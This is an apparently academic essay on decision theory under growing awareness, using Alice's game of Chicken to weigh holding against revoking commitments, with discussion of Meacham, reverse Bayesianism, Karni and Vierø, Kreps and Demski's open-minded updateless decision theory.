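She might also become aware of a relevant type of driver but miss a related fact. Suppose she becomes aware of Crazy types and settles on p = 0.2, but hasn't thought of the police, who take nearly all such drivers off the road. Had she thought of the police too, she would have settled on p = 0.01, which makes holding worth −0.1 and revising −1. Instead she revises, and by the judgement she would make if she were aware of both, she would have done better to remain ignorant of Crazy types. An open-minded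 agent will correct this mistake if it thinks of the police before it swerves.

Alice also has to judge how likely Crazy types should have seemed at time 0 while setting aside the dare that made her think of them. A student who discovers a topic in a book doesn't have this problem. His professor is also on his side, whereas the predictor that prompts Alice's discovery may be a Normal type that profits from it.

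It still seems reasonable to assume by default that a more aware self is the better judge. But there are exceptions, and Alice can't always tell when she is in one.

A larger gap lies between this claim and the conclusion. If Alice should defer to a version of herself that knows more, then by the same reasoning she should defer to the version that also takes the dare into account, which knows the most and swerves at every p. Deference gives her a reason to replace her old prior with a better one, but not to leave out the evidence from the dare.

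That depends on the ordinary argument for being updateless, which is that an agent who responds to dares as evidence will face more of them. But an open-minded agent with p above 1/10 also faces more dares, from every Normal type. The authors replied in the same discussion that revising when awareness grows gives others a reason only to make the agent aware of things it would have wanted to be aware of from the start.

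The example supports this if expected value is calculated with the revised prior. At p = 0.5, an Alice who thinks of Crazy types gets −1, while an Alice who never thinks of them gets −5. Awareness makes her better off overall, even though she gets one point less against Normal types. At p = 0.05, an Alice who reacts to dares as evidence gets −1 when she could have had −0.5. Awareness therefore differs from evidence, but Dagon could accept this only if he first accepted the revised prior.

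### Meacham's precedent

Judging an action by a plan made from the agent's starting point is an older idea. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) responds to the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had collected cases in which agents end up badly off because they can't bind themselves in advance. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes apple, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden. Whatever she does with the others, she is better off taking the piece in front of her, so she takes them all and is expelled.

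Arntzenius and his co-authors held that this was no fault in standard decision theory, since an Eve who could bind herself would stop in time. Meacham replied that this amounts to saying that she would be all right in some other situation. He offered a rule for agents who can't bind themselves, under which they do what they would have bound themselves to do. He called it cohesive decision theory. It values a strategy s as

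Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : s) is the agent's initial credence in w supposing that she follows s, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to w. A credence is a degree of belief. The agent then takes whatever action the best strategy prescribes for the situation she is in.

This is almost the same formula that Alice maximises. It also makes "revoking a commitment" sound less drastic, because Meacham's agent doesn't need to have made a commitment, or even a plan. If Alice follows his rule, her earlier resolution to dare doesn't by itself bind her. She follows whichever policy is best from the starting point, and if that is *dds*, her resolution was a mistake about which policy was best.

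The answer depends on what counts as her initial credences, and Meacham considers three readings. The first uses the credences she actually started with. Those left out Crazy types, so on this reading Alice holds, and Meacham's rule supports the closed-minded agent. He finds this reading uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to favour a person's first credences over, say, her last. He prefers to use her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. A third, related reading uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation.

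The last two readings favour the open-minded agent, at least if a person with ideal or proper credences would have thought of Crazy types. In the comments on the post, one of the authors singled out the ideal subject as especially relevant to changing awareness. Alice's approach still differs from using ur-priors, which leave out all evidence, because she goes back only to the start of the game and keeps whatever she knew by then.

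Meacham also gives a version for agents who are unsure what their initial credences were. They average over the possibilities, using their current beliefs. This would help Alice, who is unlikely to settle on a single p. If she thinks it equally likely that she should have started with 0.04 or 0.2, the average is 0.12, so holding is worth −1.2 and she revises.

Meacham's later paper, *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, comes closer to the idea of a prior one should have had. It discusses someone whose starting credences broke a rule of rationality, for instance by failing to match the known chances. When she receives new evidence, she could update the faulty credences, or work out what they should have been and update those. Meacham thinks the second course is better, because one should correct a mistake instead of building on it. He lists learning about new theories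 among the other reasons people have turned to ur-priors. Alice's case is closely parallel, though she broke no rule by failing to think of Crazy types.

Meacham's 2010 paper gives the authors less support on whether Alice should trust her later self. He says that a decision rule should ideally recommend itself, meaning that an agent who used it to choose a rule would choose that same rule. But he makes an exception for cases like that of someone who knows a coin landed heads and knows she will forget this before she can bet. She has no reason to want her later self to bet on its own judgement. To exclude such cases, he considers only agents who expect to update on evidence in the standard way. Awareness growth isn't standard updating, so his suggestion that cohesive rules recommend themselves doesn't automatically extend to Alice.

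His defence of the rule is also modest. He replies that people who ask why an agent should act on her initial credences rather than her current ones are usually already assuming standard decision theory. He thinks we have reason to accept a cohesive rule to the extent that it gives intuitively correct verdicts, and he concedes that some of its verdicts are counterintuitive.

One of these arises in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The first box contains a million dollars if a predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and the second always contains a thousand. On the evidential version of Meacham's rule, which uses ordinary conditional probabilities, the player takes only the first box, whatever she sees in it. She usually leaves with a million dollars, but in the rare cases when the predictor is wrong, she takes an empty box and leaves behind a thousand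 dollars she can see. Similarly, at p = 0.05, Alice drives into a Crazy type she has already recognised.

In Meacham's other example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his rule she should go, even though she will probably drink. The rule values each strategy as if the agent will carry it out. The −0.5 that Alice expects from holding at p = 0.05 depends on the same assumption. If Alice would lose her nerve at the last moment, a Normal type will know this and dare, and she will get −1.

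## Which probabilities decide whether value was lost

Alice may do much worse than −0.5 by holding to her commitment, because that figure assumes that one driver in twenty is a Crazy type. If a third of drivers are Crazy types, she will crash in about a third of her games, whatever probability she assigns to meeting one.

Whether revising gives up expected value therefore depends on which probabilities are used to calculate it. Macé and colleagues use the revised prior. Dagon used two other sets of probabilities at different points in the discussion, which may be why the two sides had trouble finding where they disagreed.

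### One policy, three scores

Compared with holding, revising costs Alice one point against every Normal type and saves her nine against every Crazy type. If x is the probability of a Crazy type, her average gain from revising is

9x − (1 − x) = 10x − 1.

The dispute is about what to put in for x.

Under Alice's original prior, x is 0, so revising loses a point. Dagon used this prior when he wrote that if she gives irrational opponents no chance, "correctly or in-", she should commit or else give up expected value on her current knowledge. This is hard to dispute as advice for the start of the game, but it works less well for judging what she does after the dare, because her original prior gave a dare no chance of happening. Revising would also lose a point under that prior even if every driver were actually a Crazy type and holding meant crashing every time.

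In the revised prior, x is p, so revising is better when p is above 1/10.

The third candidate for x is q, the actual share of Crazy types among Alice's counterparts. Holding is then worth −10q and revising is worth −1, so revising is better when q is above 1/10. If she played many times, her average payoffs from holding and revising would be close to these values.

### When p and q disagree

An open-minded Alice acts on p, but her results depend on q.

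| p | q | What Alice does | Her average result | Result of the other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Revises | −1 | −0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | Holds | −3 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Revises | −1 | −3 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | Holds | −0.2 | −1 |

In the bottom two rows, p is fairly inaccurate but on the same side of 1/10 as q, so the error does no harm. In the top row, Alice believes that revising gains her four points a game (−1 instead of −5), but it actually loses her 0.8. In the second row, she expects −0.5 from holding but gets −3.

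The top row is Dagon's complaint that Alice lost value because she "gave too much weight to the crazy opponent". The authors replied that they weren't sure what "too much" meant. If p is the only probability under discussion, the phrase means nothing, because p can't be too high relative to itself. In his last comment, Dagon wrote that the model left out the actual distribution of normal and crazy opponents, and the loss from failing to commit against a normal one. Judged against that distribution, "too much weight" means that p is above 1/10 and q is below it.

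The paper had already answered that an agent using the more aware prior would disagree that it had lost value. Alice in the top row would disagree, but she would be wrong about her results.

The actual distribution doesn't establish Dagon's general claim, though. In the second row, Alice loses two points a game because she refuses to revise. She can also lose more by wrongly holding than by wrongly revising. If she holds when she should have revised, she loses 10q − 1 points, which can be as much as nine. If she revises when she should have held, she loses 1 − 10q, which is never more than one. And q may not be small. Dagon himself remarked that a crazy opponent is interchangeable with a normal one who committed first, so q is high on a road where many drivers have already thrown out their steering wheels.

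Alice can't use q instead of p because she doesn't know q. A single game gives her no tally of counterparts to estimate it from, and q depends on which drivers count as her counterparts. They could be everyone who uses the road, or only people who agree to play Chicken, who are presumably less cautious. She still needs some way to choose p. Macé and colleagues would like an agent to have principles for assigning a prior to any list of possibilities, and to reapply them whenever the list grows.

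### Counting types

The simplest such principle is indifference, which gives equal probability to each possibility. With two types of driver, p is 1/2, and Alice revises.

Pettigrew gives an example of someone who applies this principle as her list of possibilities grows. She doesn't know her friend Jan's politics, so she assigns 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. Then she learns that liberals are either ordoliberals or classical liberals. She knows nothing about how common any of these views are, so she now assigns 1/4 to each of the four. Her reason is that she would have set these priors if she had known the longer list from the start. Alice is meant to reason in almost exactly the same way.

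It also shows why indifference is a poor guide in Chicken. The probability that Jan is a liberal rose from 1/3 to 1/2 only because someone found a distinction among liberals. In the same way, p depends on how Alice divides drivers into types, even when the drivers themselves are the same. If she separates drivers who dare on principle from drivers who dare by mistake, she has three types, two of them Crazy, and p rises to 2/3. If she thinks of ten types of driver who would yield and one who wouldn't, p falls to 1/11 and she holds.

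### Asking where the drivers come from

Macé and colleagues think it slightly more realistic for Alice to consider the evolutionary processes that might have shaped her counterparts, and what mixture of types each process would produce. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.3 to a process that leaves 20% Crazy types and 0.7 to one that leaves 1%. Then

p = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067,

so holding is worth −0.67, and she holds. The numbers are invented, but unlike indifference, this method at least aims at q. If she has the processes right, p will be close to the actual share.

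She could also use a record of earlier games, as long as she had it before this one began. If something has happened s times in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that it happens next time. Suppose Alice knows of nine drivers who met an opponent committed to daring, and all nine swerved. She had no concept of a Crazy type then, but she can now see that none of the nine was Crazy. With s = 0 and n = 9, the rule gives p = 1/11, and she narrowly holds. With only seven such drivers it would give 1/9, and she would revise.

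*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the rule assumes the trials are independent and alike, and that every underlying frequency was equally plausible beforehand. Laplace applied it to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that it was suitable only for someone who knew nothing else about the mechanism. Alice does know something about drivers, but a short record of how they behaved still seems a better basis for p than the number of types she can think of.

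### Keeping the old ratios

The rule that economists and philosophers have studied most is reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, someone who becomes aware of a new possibility keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates it with a weather forecast. You give 0.4 to rain and cold, 0.1 to snow and cold, and the rest to other weather. Then you realise that it might be misty. If you give mist 0.2, every other probability shrinks by a fifth, so rain and cold falls to 0.32 and snow and cold to 0.08, which keeps their ratio at four to one.

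In the paper's version of the game, Alice starts with a single type, so she has no old ratios for the rule to preserve. To apply the rule, suppose instead that she originally thought the other driver was a local with probability 0.8 and a visitor with probability 0.2, and that all of them were Normal types. She then adds Crazy types as a third group with probability p. At p = 0.05, the two old groups get 0.76 and 0.19. At p = 0.5, they get 0.4 and 0.1. The ratio stays at four to one in both cases, but she holds to her commitment in the first and revises it in the second. Her decision depends only on p, which the rule does not constrain.

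The ratios could matter in a richer bargaining problem, where an agent already had several kinds of counterpart in mind. But the rule that keeps them fixed has counterexamples. In one from Mahtani, you are staying at Bob's flat, which he shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then you realize there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

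Mahtani shows that the natural repair, which lets the probability of "a tenant" grow and keeps only the ratio between Bob and the landlord, goes wrong for a fair coin. Suppose you believe that the tails side of a ten pence coin always shows a lion, and then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Keeping heads and the lion equally likely would push heads below one half to make room for Stonehenge. But heads and tails should obviously stay equally likely, and only the lion should lose probability. The coin and the singer have the same formal structure but need different treatment, so no rule based only on the old probabilities can get both right.

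The difference can change what Alice does. Suppose she thought that nine in ten drivers were locals and one in ten was a visitor. She then discovers that some visitors are Crazy types, who are twice as common as Normal visitors. If her one in ten was a sound estimate of all visitors, she should treat the discovery like the coin. The probability of a visitor stays at one tenth, two thirds of that goes to Crazy types, and p is 0.067, so she holds. If she reached one in ten by counting only the visitors she knew about, she should treat the discovery like the extra tenant, keeping locals and Normal visitors at nine to one and adding the Crazy types on top. The proportions are then 9 to 1 to 2 and p is 2/12, so she revises.

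Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from Mahtani's cases that awareness growth has two stages. A person first revises her picture of what is possible, then extends her beliefs to the new possibilities. Reverse Bayesianism is a proposal for the second stage, and Roussos argues that it needs a theory of the first. For Alice, the first stage includes deciding whether her tenth already covered the Crazy visitors.

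In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson give a different sort of counterexample, in which the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You now think an affair is less likely relative to their simply being good friends, and this is not irrational.

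A defender of the rule could say that the agent first became aware of the party and kept her ratios, then learned something that changed them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as ad hoc, because nothing would have prompted the learning in the second step. They think that becoming aware of more changes how a person understands the possibilities she already had, so there is no general way to identify the beliefs she should leave alone.

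Schipper (2025), who helped to build the model behind Alice's three histories, asks in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* why an agent should keep her old ratios once the list of possibilities behind them proves incomplete. Suppose she is 90% confident in a prior that makes two events equally likely and 10% confident in one that makes the first event twice as likely as the second, and she acts on whichever prior she trusts most. When her awareness grows, the even prior can be extended in ten ways, and she splits her 90% equally among them, giving each 9%. The other prior has only one extension, which keeps the full 10%, so she acts on it and abandons her old ratios, even though her doubt about them was small.

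However, the result depends on her picking a single favourite, which is a risky way to choose p. Suppose Alice is 90% confident that q is 0.02 and 10% confident that it is 0.9. If she acts on her favourite, she uses 0.02 and holds. But her average for q is 0.108, which makes holding worth −1.08, so by her own estimate she does slightly better if she revises.

Schipper still expects reverse Bayesianism to have a great future in economics, because it makes the effects of awareness easier to calculate, but Alice can't use it to work out p. Pettigrew doubts that much else could determine p, unless rationality allows only one set of probabilities for any given body of evidence. He took six arguments for the standard rule of updating on evidence and applied them to awareness growth. They supported three different norms, ranging from one he finds implausibly strict to one he calls "Anything Goes".

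If any revised prior is allowed, the claim that no expected value was lost becomes rather weak. One Alice could settle on p = 0.05 and keep her commitment, while another with the same evidence could settle on p = 0.2 and revise it. Each would conclude from her own revised prior that she had given up no expected value and that the other had.

### A hypothesis suggested by the dare

Even a good method is awkward for Alice to apply. She wants the probability she should have given to Crazy types before the game, but she is thinking about them only because a car is coming straight at her.

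Suppose that p should be 0.05, so she ought to hold. If an agent holds, a dare is proof of a Crazy type. If she lets that proof affect her prior, p rises to nearly 1 and she revises. But if an agent revises, a dare proves nothing, so p goes back to 0.05. Then she ought to hold, and the reasoning starts again. Letting the dare affect the prior therefore biases an agent's answer and may leave it with no stable answer.

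A related puzzle in philosophy is the problem of old evidence. Glymour argued that on a Bayesian account, a fact that everyone already knows can't support a new theory, because the fact's probability is 1 with or without the theory. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) rejects this argument and holds that what Einstein already knew gave general relativity considerable support. But it warns that a theorist who derives a theory partly from the data it is meant to explain may fit the theory too closely to those data and overestimate how probable it makes them.

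Alice's hypothesis fits the dare perfectly because she came up with it to explain the dare. "He dares whatever I do" and "he dares on Tuesdays" would also fit. A perfect fit is therefore no reason to think a hypothesis was likely beforehand.

Alice could judge the hypothesis by a feature that the dare can't affect, such as its simplicity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* defends priors of this kind, using a measure of simplicity based on Kolmogorov's work. The dare can't influence such a prior, because a hypothesis is equally simple whenever someone thinks of it. But the prior also seems to leave out nearly everything else. A driver who always dares is much easier to describe than one who foresees Alice's policy and makes the best response to it, so she might well conclude from simplicity alone that most drivers are Crazy types.

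More practically, she can imagine that a passenger had mentioned Crazy types before the game. If she would have given them a probability of 0.05 then but gives them 0.4 now, the difference comes from the dare, and she should go back to 0.05.

Mahtani's view of awareness growth fits this check well. She argues that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. Another tenant would hardly surprise you in a flat that looked like communal accommodation, but would astonish you in a small flat where you had stayed many times. You would have bet differently on the two possibilities, even though neither had consciously occurred to you. If Alice was like this, she had something close to a probability for Crazy types all along, and the dare only brought it to mind. Her original and revised priors would then be much closer than the game suggests, and so would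 Dagon's position and the authors'. But her hidden attitude might have been a bad one, and the authors want the probability she should have had.

The passenger check can't remove the bias that may arise if someone chose what Alice becomes aware of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a principal who offers contracts to an agent and can learn from the agent about cost types it had never considered. The agent may reveal these types for its own advantage, so if the principal extends its old beliefs to every new type, it may assign probability to types that would have had no reason to reveal anything. The paper therefore keeps the old probability ratios only among types that the principal can't rule out once it is aware of them.

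### Whether a prior can be correct

So far we have assumed that p can be right or wrong. Many Bayesians would object that a prior is just an agent's opinion and can't be either. Abram Demski discussed this objection in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory.

Demski worries that an updateless agent can keep acting on a bad prior forever. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to respond to evidence in the ordinary way. The agent finds itself on Earth. If the reward is large enough, that policy is still best by the agent's prior, and the agent will turn down good bargains on Earth for a reward from lizards that don't exist. Alice has the opposite problem, because her prior left out something real. But a closed-minded Alice is also acting on probabilities she no longer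 believes.

Demski attributes the objection to an imaginary interlocutor, who says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, because that is the most accurate description of reality it can give. The interlocutor adds that an agent that compares other sets of beliefs with its own, by how well they would guide its decisions, will rate its own best.

Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Someone can think a better-informed friend has more accurate beliefs than she does without knowing what those beliefs are. The interlocutor accepts this, but says she can then learn her friend's beliefs and update on them in the usual way, without changing her prior. Demski answers that the better set of beliefs may be too large for the agent to have considered in advance. Alice's situation is similar, because she couldn't have planned for what a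 more aware self would think about Crazy types without first thinking of them.

An example about programming an AI persuades the interlocutor. He wants to give the AI exactly the prior that humans have, but humans aren't sure what their prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates and the AI could find out which is right. He agrees that the AI should find out and use the right one, instead of acting forever on a 50–50 mixture. Demski then points out that humans are in the same position, because they too are still working out which prior to endorse.

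The interlocutor's objection supports the closed-minded agent less than it might seem to. "Trust the prior you have" was good advice to Alice at the start, when she had no other. By the time she is at the wheel, she has thought of Crazy types and her prior includes them, so trusting it means using p.

It is harder to say what would make p correct. Demski calls probabilities of this kind "subjectively objective". In a footnote, he says he regards a coin toss as fair if he can naturally see it as one of a sequence of tosses that come up heads about half the time, with no further pattern that he could exploit. If we apply this to Chicken, the correct p is the share of Crazy types in the sequence of drivers that Alice's opponent naturally belongs to, which is q or close to it. A defender of open-mindedness who follows Demski this far should therefore accept Dagon's top row as a real loss, though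 Alice may have been unable to avoid it.

She can reduce such losses if she learns about q, but how much she learns depends on what she does. The Alice who knew of nine drivers, all of whom swerved, sets p at 1/11, holds, and crashes. The dare did not belong in her prior for that game, but she knows about it when the next one starts. Her record is now one Crazy type in ten, so Laplace's rule gives 2/12, and she revises from then on.

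Now every driver dares, whether Normal or Crazy, and Alice gets −1 each time, so her games no longer give her any evidence about q. If q is really 0.02, she is losing 0.8 points a game and will never find out by playing. If she wrongly held instead, she would see the crashes and could correct herself. Wrongly revising therefore loses fewer points per game than wrongly holding, but it is harder to discover.

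She could break out of this by holding for a while as an experiment. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents that similarly accept a worse result now to learn how the causes in their world work and choose better later. With her estimate at 1/6, Alice expects to lose about two thirds of a point in each trial game. If the next nine drivers all swerve, her estimate falls to 2/21 and she goes back to holding. If q is 0.02, there is an 83% chance that they will.

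## Whether the agent would leave its commitment open from the start

Dagon's second argument is that Alice would have nothing to revise if she had allowed for surprises before the game began. He wrote that we can't defend her by saying that her probabilities are wrong and she is about to learn better ones, because she doesn't have the better ones yet. We can say that she knows her picture of other drivers is imperfect and should be somewhat conservative. But in his view, that only gives her a different set of probabilities, just as specific as the old set. She should use those to decide whether to commit, and then keep to that decision.

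### Conservation of expected evidence

Dagon based this on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that an agent can't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction. Suppose Alice is about to ask a mechanic how common Crazy types are, and thinks her probability afterward is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.15. Then her probability now should be the average, 0.08.

In Dagon's view, this rules out any appeal to what Alice will think later. She should make any correction to her probabilities that she can foresee now, and a correction she can't foresee gives her no reason to act differently. The authors replied that an agent may know its awareness could grow without expecting its assessment of any policy to change. This reply is consistent with the rule, but it doesn't yet explain why Alice should prepare to revise.

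### The catch-all

To be conservative in the way Dagon suggests, Alice needs a catch-all hypothesis that the other driver is of some type she hasn't thought of. Let c be the probability of this hypothesis, and let L be her average loss from always daring if it is true. She loses nothing by always daring against a Normal type, so her expected payoff from committing is −cL. Suppose that unfamiliar drivers, like Normal types, would dare if they expected her to swerve. Her expected payoff from not committing is then −1, so she won't commit if cL is greater than 1.

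Suppose c is 0.2. If four in ten unfamiliar drivers would crash into her and the rest would swerve, L is 4 and committing is worth −0.8, so she commits. If six in ten would crash into her, L is 6 and committing is worth −1.2, so she doesn't. L can't exceed 10 in this game, so she always commits if the catch-all has a probability below 1/10.

When a crash is worse, a much smaller chance of one is enough to stop her from committing. With the textbook payoffs, where a crash loses her 1,000, the threshold was 2 in 1,001. If c is 0.2 and only one unfamiliar driver in a hundred would crash into her, the chance of a crash is 0.002, which is just over the threshold. Alice's decision would then depend on guessing, to within about one percentage point, what share of drivers she can't describe would crash into her.

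The catch-all does solve one problem from the original game. Alice no longer gives zero probability to the other driver daring, so she can still use Bayes' rule when it happens. If she has committed to daring, she concludes that the other driver is of a type she hadn't thought of.

The authors agreed that Alice can and should include a catch-all, which could reduce the risk of bad commitments, but they said it doesn't settle what she should do once she thinks of a specific new type. Suppose c was 0.1 and L was 4, so that committing was worth −0.4 and she committed. The other driver dares, she thinks of Crazy types, and she decides she should have given them a probability of 0.2 all along. She should hold to her commitment by her old estimate (−0.4 against −1) but revise it by her new one (−2 against −1). Although she followed Dagon's advice, she still has to choose between her earlier and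 later judgement.

She doesn't always have to choose between the estimates. Crazy types might be the drivers she had been allowing for, and she might still think 0.04 was about right for them. Then she should hold under both estimates, and Dagon is right that she needs no revision.

Open-mindedness can also make an agent firmer. An Alice whose catch-all was worth −1.2 begins the game uncommitted. If a dare makes her think of Crazy types and she settles on a probability of 0.05 for all drivers who won't yield, always daring becomes the better policy under her revised prior, with an expected value of −0.5. An open-minded Alice therefore dares, although she had planned to swerve.

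### What leaving the commitment open is worth

Alice may still gain by waiting to see what she comes to believe, even though conservation of expected evidence limits what she can expect to believe. Suppose she will reach one of the mechanic's two figures, this time by thinking of new types during the game. She can't say what the types will be, but she thinks that the two figures are equally likely and that whichever she reaches will be accurate.

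| Alice's policy | If 1% of drivers won't yield | If 15% won't yield | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold whatever she comes to think | −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Swerve after any dare | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hold if she settles on 0.01, revise if she settles on 0.15 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.55 |

Her probability at the start is 0.08, as the rule requires. If she had to choose between committing permanently and not committing at all, she would commit, with an expected value of −0.8. But she does better by leaving the commitment open, and she can work this out at the start from the probabilities she already has. Dagon's method therefore recommends a revocable commitment in this case, which seems to conflict with his claim that any mechanism for revoking gives up value.

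The advantage depends on her later judgement being sound. If Normal types could always bring her to 0.15, the last policy would yield −1 in both columns, and she would do better to commit permanently.

### Exceptions and revocations

Alice could also prepare for surprises by writing an exception into her commitment. The union leader might swear to refuse anything under 5% unless independent auditors confirm that 5% would bankrupt the company. If they confirm it, she can accept 4% and keep her oath, but accepting 4% without their confirmation would revoke it. The employer knew the condition in advance and could use it only by satisfying the auditors.

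A general clause such as "revise if I become aware of something relevant" is harder to classify. Like the auditors' exception, it is adopted beforehand, and Alice follows her policy when she acts on it. But the auditors' exception specifies a condition that others can check and what happens when it is met. Under the general clause, Alice decides what counts as relevant, and she works out what to do only after the discovery. This leaves very little commitment, as it would if a union leader swore to refuse 4% "unless I think of something that changes my mind".

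It therefore seems better to treat the general clause as revocability that the agent has announced in advance. One of the authors came close to this view in the discussion, agreeing with a commenter that an agent doesn't really get to commit its future self. Instead, it does what it would have committed to under a reconstructed prior.

Against a perfect predictor, Alice's payoffs are the same whether she calls swerving an exception or a revocation. A Normal type cares only whether she will swerve after its dare, and if she will, she gets −1. Dagon's objection therefore applies to the clause as much as to an unannounced change of mind. Alice loses less from the auditors' exception because the employer can't easily trigger it.

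### Models of agents who expect surprises

Economists have studied how someone should choose when she suspects that her list of possibilities is incomplete. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add an outcome called "none of the above" to the ones a decision maker can describe. They prove that if her choices satisfy certain conditions, she acts as if she assigns this outcome a probability and a utility.

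Their example is a choice between two medicines. Either may succeed or fail, but one is new and might have side effects that nobody has imagined. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, that the old medicine succeeds 70% of the time, and that the new one succeeds 75% of the time, fails 15% and does something unforeseen in the remaining 10%. If the unforeseen outcome has utility u, the new medicine has an expected utility of 0.75 + 0.1u and the old one 0.7, so she takes the new one if u is above −0.5.

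This supports Dagon's claim that an agent can account for its ignorance in its present probabilities. But in Karni and Vierø's model, u expresses the decision maker's attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement, and need not be an estimate of how bad the side effects will be. If Alice's L also expresses such an attitude, a fearful Alice and an excited Alice could make opposite decisions about committing without either being mistaken about drivers.

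A discovery may also change how much the decision maker thinks she is still missing. Mapping a new region of the Earth left less of it unknown, but discovering the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had thought to ask. Alice might give Crazy types a probability of 0.05 and then reflect that if she missed them, she may have missed others. If she gives another 0.06 to further drivers who won't yield, the total is 0.11 and she revises, though Crazy types alone would not have been enough.

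Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, extends this approach to many periods. The decision maker in her model can plan for future discoveries as far as she can describe them, but no contingent plan is sure to remain optimal after a discovery. Her choices are consistent looking forward, but after a discovery she may change course while still maintaining that her original plan was right for what she was aware of when she made it. Dagon could accept all of this. But Vierø assumes that nobody can commit to a future course of action, so her model can't show whether Alice should commit.

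An older line of work infers what people expect from how much they will give up to keep their options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. He assumed that a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one contained in it. Under some further conditions, she acts as if she values a menu x at

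V(x) = Σ max U(b, s),

where s runs over her possible future tastes, U(b, s) is what item b would be worth to her under taste s, and the maximum is over the items on the menu.

Suppose a diner might develop either of two tastes. Under the first, fish is worth 3 and steak 1. Under the second, fish is worth 0 and steak 2. If we value a menu by adding up the worth of its best dish under each taste, a menu with only fish is worth 3 + 0 = 3, one with only steak is worth 1 + 2 = 3, and one with both is worth 3 + 2 = 5. She can value the larger menu without being able to say what might change her taste. Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies, and on that reading it gives a reason to keep options open in case of surprises one can't name.

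If we apply this model to Chicken, Alice should never throw out her steering wheel, since a driver with a wheel can do everything a driver without one can do, and more. The model gives the wrong answer because it assumes that having more options is never worse, which Schelling denied about bargaining.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) drops this assumption. It allows that someone may prefer a shorter menu because she fears temptation, finds long menus hard to think about, or sees a strategic advantage in being committed. The paper uses menus of lotteries to identify which future tastes she wants to leave room for and which she wants to guard against.

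A model like this can represent Alice's wish to commit, but it doesn't include the other driver, who gives her the reason to. It also distinguishes contingencies only by what her later self would prefer, and her later self would prefer to swerve after a dare from either type. The model would therefore treat the two dares as one contingency, and her choice would show only whether, on balance, she wanted the option of swerving. We would have to go back to the game to work out how much each type contributed to that balance.

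None of these models has an adversary whose behaviour depends on the decision maker's openness to surprises. A Normal type may dare because Alice is prepared to revise her commitment, whereas a medicine's side effects don't depend on whether the patient is prepared for them.

### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An open-minded agent could stop being open-minded by committing to a known policy from now on. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons to do so, and think the agent would want to only if at least one of them holds.

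The agent may find that open-mindedness takes too much computation. If Alice needs three seconds to work out a revised prior and the cars will meet in two, she does better with a policy she can follow without recalculating. A union leader who had to reconsider her strike plan every time someone raised a new consideration might never finish negotiating.

The agent may also expect open-mindedness to give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Suppose the union leader has watched her predecessors become friendly with management and end up believing that every offer was fair. She thinks they were wrong and expects the same to happen to her. She doesn't regard that future self as a better judge, so she has no reason to defer to it and might bind herself now.

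The remaining possibility is that others respond differently to an open-minded agent and a closed-minded one, all else being equal. The paper's example is that a closed-minded policy may be easier for other agents to simulate, and so more effective as a commitment. Suppose that p, the chance that the other driver is bent on daring, is 0.05. With perfect prediction, an open-minded Alice would hold, just as a closed-minded one would. But suppose one in ten Normal types can't follow an open-minded Alice's reasoning, wrongly expects her to swerve, and dares. If she holds, the chance of facing a dare is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, so holding is worth −1.45 and she does better to swerve, which gets her −1. If every Normal type can predict a closed-minded Alice, she holds and gets −0.5. Closing her mind therefore gains her half a point, even though her estimate of p hasn't changed.

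In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove results about the closely related question of when an agent would leave its own way of deciding unchanged. They start with an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once, and assume that the world is "fair", meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Under that assumption, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

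In a fair world, self-modification can't be strictly better, because for any policy that involves it, there is another that behaves identically without it. Suppose one driver welds her steering wheel in place, while another only pretends to and then drives straight on whenever the first would. The two are indistinguishable from the outside, so they do equally well.

Each of the three reasons for closing one's mind breaks an assumption of this proof. If thinking is costly, or if counterparts can read a simple policy more easily than a complicated one, one agent can do better than another that behaves identically. If the agent's later beliefs differ from its present ones, it no longer has a single prior by which to judge both policies.

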